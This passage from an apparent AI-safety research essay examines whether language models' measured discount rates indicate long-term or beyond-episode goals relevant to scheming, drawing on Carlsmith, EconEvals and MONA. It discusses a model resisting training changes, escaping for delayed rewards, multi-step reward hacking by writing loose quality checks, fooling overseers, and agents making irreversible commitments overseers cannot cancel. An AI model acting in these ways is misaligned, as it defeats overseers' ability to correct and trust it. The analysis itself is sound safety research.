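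Longer tasks wouldn't soon change this. METR's original plot showed the length of task that leading models can complete doubling about every four months. If that continued from 16 hours, it would pass 2,000 hours, a working year, in about 28 months. An agent would probably finish such a task faster than a person, but even if it took a full year, the result would keep 95% of its value at an annual discount rate of 5.3%.

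A high discount rate is also the wrong way to confine an agent to its episode. An agent that discounted exponentially and valued a result one day away at 1% of an immediate one would value a result 12 hours away at 10%, so it would neglect the later hours of a day-long task. A developer who wants an agent to work hard until the episode ends and care about nothing afterward needs to give it a goal with a deadline. Exponential and hyperbolic discount curves have no such cutoff. Measured discount rates don't make models short-sighted, and they also can't show whether a model's concern stops at some point.

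### Is the measured preference the model's own?

The Qwen models' questionnaire scores changed when the prompt gave them a different character, and the models in *EconEvals* were choosing for a user, so the measured discount rates may reflect the role a model was given rather than its own preferences. A defender of the argument can reply that every working agent has some role. If a model manages a pension fund patiently because its prompt describes it as a fund manager, it makes the same investments as it would if the patience were its own.

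The reply works for everyday conduct but much less well for scheming. A scheming model has to keep the same goal across many conversations with different prompts until it gets a chance to act on it. A time preference that shifts with a sentence about the speaker's job is unlikely to be that stable.

Agents have some leanings that don't come from their instructions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), a language model agent moved through small grid worlds. When it needed a key to unlock a door on the way to its goal, it always succeeded. But worthless objects that looked like goals also systematically influenced it. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from its training text to associate keys with progress in games, and that the task in the prompt didn't always override this association. A leaning towards later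 rewards could persist in the same way. To find out, researchers would have to test whether an agent still favours later rewards when its instructions give it no reason to.

### Do answers about money predict what an agent does?

Suppose an agent's only aim is to have as many trees as possible alive in 2100, and it can invest at a continuously compounded 5.3% a year. If it is offered $100 now or $104 in a year, it should take the $100, because that would grow to $105.44 in a year and buy more trees. If the later payment is $106 instead, it should wait. *EconEvals* would give this agent an implied rate of 5.3% and a perfect reliability score.

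An assistant that has no interest in anything after the current conversation and wants only to give good advice would make the same choices for a user with the same investment. It would therefore receive the same scores, even though its goals reach a few minutes ahead and the other agent's reach more than 70 years. Cohen and colleagues' warning about inferring preferences from choices about money applies more strongly to models, whose goals are much less familiar than people's.

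A model's behaviour is better evidence of its goals than its answers to direct questions. Three models that valued a partner's payoff when asked directly gave it almost no weight in games. But behaviour is hard to interpret, because an agent that plans badly will look short-sighted even if it values distant outcomes.

The best defence of this premise is that patience with money and concern for the distant future could have a common cause. Carlsmith thinks that goals in real systems may be mixed up with habits of attention and rules of thumb. If so, a model that often reasons about long-term consequences already has some of what a schemer would need, and training a model to compare a payment now with one in five years might add a little more. This idea is speculative. Researchers could test it by taking two copies of a model, lowering the discount rate for money in one, and comparing them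 on long tasks that have nothing to do with money.

### Would the concern outlast the episode?

Goals don't usually come with a time limit. A model trained to solve mathematics problems in five minutes may simply learn the goal of solving the problem, and Carlsmith notes that nothing makes the solution stop mattering after the five minutes are up. During training, a model might also learn to finish within 100 clicks or a certain number of tokens, a limit with no fixed length in days. The same limit could cover a minute in a simulation and a month in an office where people take days to reply. Keeping a goal within the episode means limiting it to some amount of calendar time, which the model may never have had reason to track.

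However, a beyond-episode goal reduces the model's reward whenever the model acts on it. If the mathematics model spent its five minutes writing a letter that urged the world to solve the problem within a century, it would score badly and training would correct it. Developers can also provoke such behaviour on purpose, by offering a coin-collecting model more coins after the episode in exchange for fewer now, and train it to refuse. Carlsmith considers this a real reason for optimism, but only before the model understands that it is in training. Once it understands, a model that wanted the later coins might refuse the offer to avoid being changed.

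A model that discounts the future steeply enough may have no reason to scheme. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a model cares about gold coins only over the next six months but can't escape for at least a year, so any coins it gained by escaping would come too late to matter to it.

The measured rates can show how impatient an agent would have to be to turn down a larger but delayed expected payoff. Suppose an agent can have one unit of what it wants today, or wait a year for a 15% chance of ten units. Ignoring the delay, waiting is worth 1.5 units on average. That falls to 1.42 at a discount rate of 5.3% a year and to 1.35 at 11.3%, so the agent waits in both cases. At GPT-4's 119%, it falls to 0.68, and the agent takes the sure unit. A drop from 119% to 11% would therefore change the agent's choice, but a further drop to 5% would not. If the fall in rates since 2023 is real, and not mainly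 a result of different prompts, it is the part of the trend that has some bearing on scheming. Smaller differences in rate also matter over decades, as the 50-year comparison showed.

### Patience and ambition

Models that choose patiently and coherently are arguably closer to having long-term goals. An agent that chooses consistently and values a result next year at 95% of what it would be worth now won't abandon a long plan at random or because the reward is too distant. If training then gave it a goal that outlasts the episode, its time preferences would do little to stop it from pursuing that goal.

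But being patient doesn't give a model a goal or make it ambitious. Carlsmith uses "ambition" to mean roughly how much a goal benefits from large amounts of power. A model that wants to make at least one paperclip, and can make a dozen today, has little reason to risk that for a small chance of taking over the world, however little it discounts the future. Many people would find a billion dollars useful but never try to start a billion-dollar company. An assistant that advises a user to wait a year for $106 rather than take $100 now shows even less ambition, because the user gets the extra $6 and conventional financial advice recommends waiting.

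The second reading currently has better support. It explains why the rates are so close to the returns on savings and investments, while the first depends on a link between money and goals that nobody has measured.

### Training on longer tasks

How far ahead future agents' goals reach will probably depend more on what developers train them to do than on anything in the discounting results. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) notes that reasoning training typically applies no discount within an episode. Training on longer episodes therefore directly rewards agents for attending to more distant consequences.

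*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) trained models from rewards alone and varied how far ahead each step earned credit for progress. When a step earned credit only for immediate progress, the models' choices resembled those of a planner that looks one step ahead. As the credit extended further ahead, the choices shifted towards those that gave the best final result. This supports the claim that training sets how far ahead an agent looks, but only up to the end of a task, because the experiment did not cover behaviour beyond that point.

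Training on long runs can also produce habits that appear where they don't help. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compared command-line agents trained at horizons labelled 4K to 16K. The agents trained at 16K were the best at recovering from trouble, but they kept going too long on tasks that agents with shorter training could already do. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in 5 of 8 attempts and took 13 steps on average, while the 16K agent succeeded in 3 of 8 and took 23. In some failures on another task, the 16K agent wrote a working script, noticed a small formatting flaw and broke the script while trying to fix it. An agent could persist like this within a task without caring about anything that happened afterwards.

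Carlsmith thinks that training on long episodes makes beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, though he calls part of his reasoning a hazy intuition. His more concrete reason is that agents trained this way practise thinking about distant consequences. But his main argument against beyond-episode goals applies equally to long and short episodes, because a model trained on month-long episodes still loses reward if it sacrifices this month's results for next year's.

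Companies can't extend episodes indefinitely, because training a model to maximise a year's actual profit would take a year for every attempt. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning is already harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. The obvious alternative is to reward a model today for actions that seem likely to raise profit next year. If that works, developers will have deliberately given the model a goal that extends beyond the episode. Carlsmith worries that they will know less about what that goal is. A reviewer may correctly predict that a plan will make the company successful in three years but miss the harm it does to others, which a reward based on actual results could take into account.

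Developers also want models to have some concern for the distant future. An assistant should refuse to help build a bomb, for example, even if the buyer plans to set it off ten years from now.

### Agents that expect to change their minds

An agent whose preferences reverse has a reason to restrict its own later choices. Strotz described people who commit themselves to a plan because they expect to abandon it otherwise. An agent with access to a computer could do the same by scheduling a payment it can't cancel, spending a budget early or deleting the tool that would let it change course.

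Whether language model agents will have this problem depends on their discount rates and on how long they work. Three of the four models scored k = 0.0016 per day on the Kirby questionnaire. An agent that discounts hyperbolically at that rate would reverse its preference between two options an hour apart only if the later one were better by less than 0.007%, so over a 16-hour task it would have negligible incentive to restrict its own later choices.

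Over years, the chooser's preference can reverse as the dates get closer. Suppose it can have 100 units on some date or 140 units a year later. It prefers the 140 when the earlier date is more than about 288 days away, and the 100 when that date is closer. If an agent with these preferences ran a long investment plan, it would want, at the start, to prevent itself from switching later. That could be a problem for the people in charge, because they may also be unable to cancel a transfer that the agent can't cancel.

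Exponential discounting at a single rate would remove this motive, but not the motive to guard a long-term goal against changes by others. An agent whose preferences don't reverse might guard its goal more consistently, because it would have the same reason to do so every day.

The idea of a later self is also odd for a language model agent, because each step may be a fresh call to the same model, which has access to its earlier plans only through notes in its context or files. Overseers can read those notes, which could serve as a commitment if later calls followed them. To test whether an agent that keeps such notes binds its later self, researchers could give it an easy way to remove a temptation before it arises.

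### Deliberately short-sighted training

Developers could also try to limit how far ahead training pushes a model to look. *MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues, proposes a method called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with later rewards as well as its immediate one. MONA credits it only with the immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects, so the foresight comes from the overseer.

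Suppose an agent writes the quality checks for a dataset at step one, then cleans the data at step two and earns reward for passing the checks. It can write strict or loose checks. The numbers below are illustrative.

| Choice at step one | Reward at step one | Reward at step two | Approval at step one | Ordinary credit for step one | MONA credit for step one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checks | 0 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
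| Loose checks | 0 | 10 | −2 | 10 | −2 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write loose checks, because they make the next step easier to pass. This is multi-step reward hacking, in which an early action sets up an undeserved reward later. Under MONA, the 10 points never count towards the first step, so the agent learns to write strict checks. It also has no reason to pursue a hidden multi-step strategy, since a step the overseer doesn't understand earns no extra approval.

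The method still depends on the overseer's judgement. If loose checks looked strict to the overseer, the agent would learn to write loose checks, although the researchers expect tricks confined to one step to be easier to deal with. The agent may also miss good plans whose first steps look pointless. Carlsmith makes the related argument that short-sighted systems can do long-range work. Someone who can't work out how to earn a billion dollars legally within a year might still recognise a good next step, so an AI that cared only about approval for its next suggestion could help them get most of the way to that goal.

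MONA narrows what training directly rewards, but that doesn't necessarily narrow the model's goals. By Carlsmith's definition, the episode shrinks to a single step, because what actually happens later never affects the credit for an action. But the overseer approves actions that look good for the future, and Carlsmith expects such rewards to carry some risk of instilling long-term goals. A discounting test wouldn't settle whether a model had such goals, since a MONA-trained assistant without them could still advise a user to wait a year for $106 because an overseer would approve of the advice.
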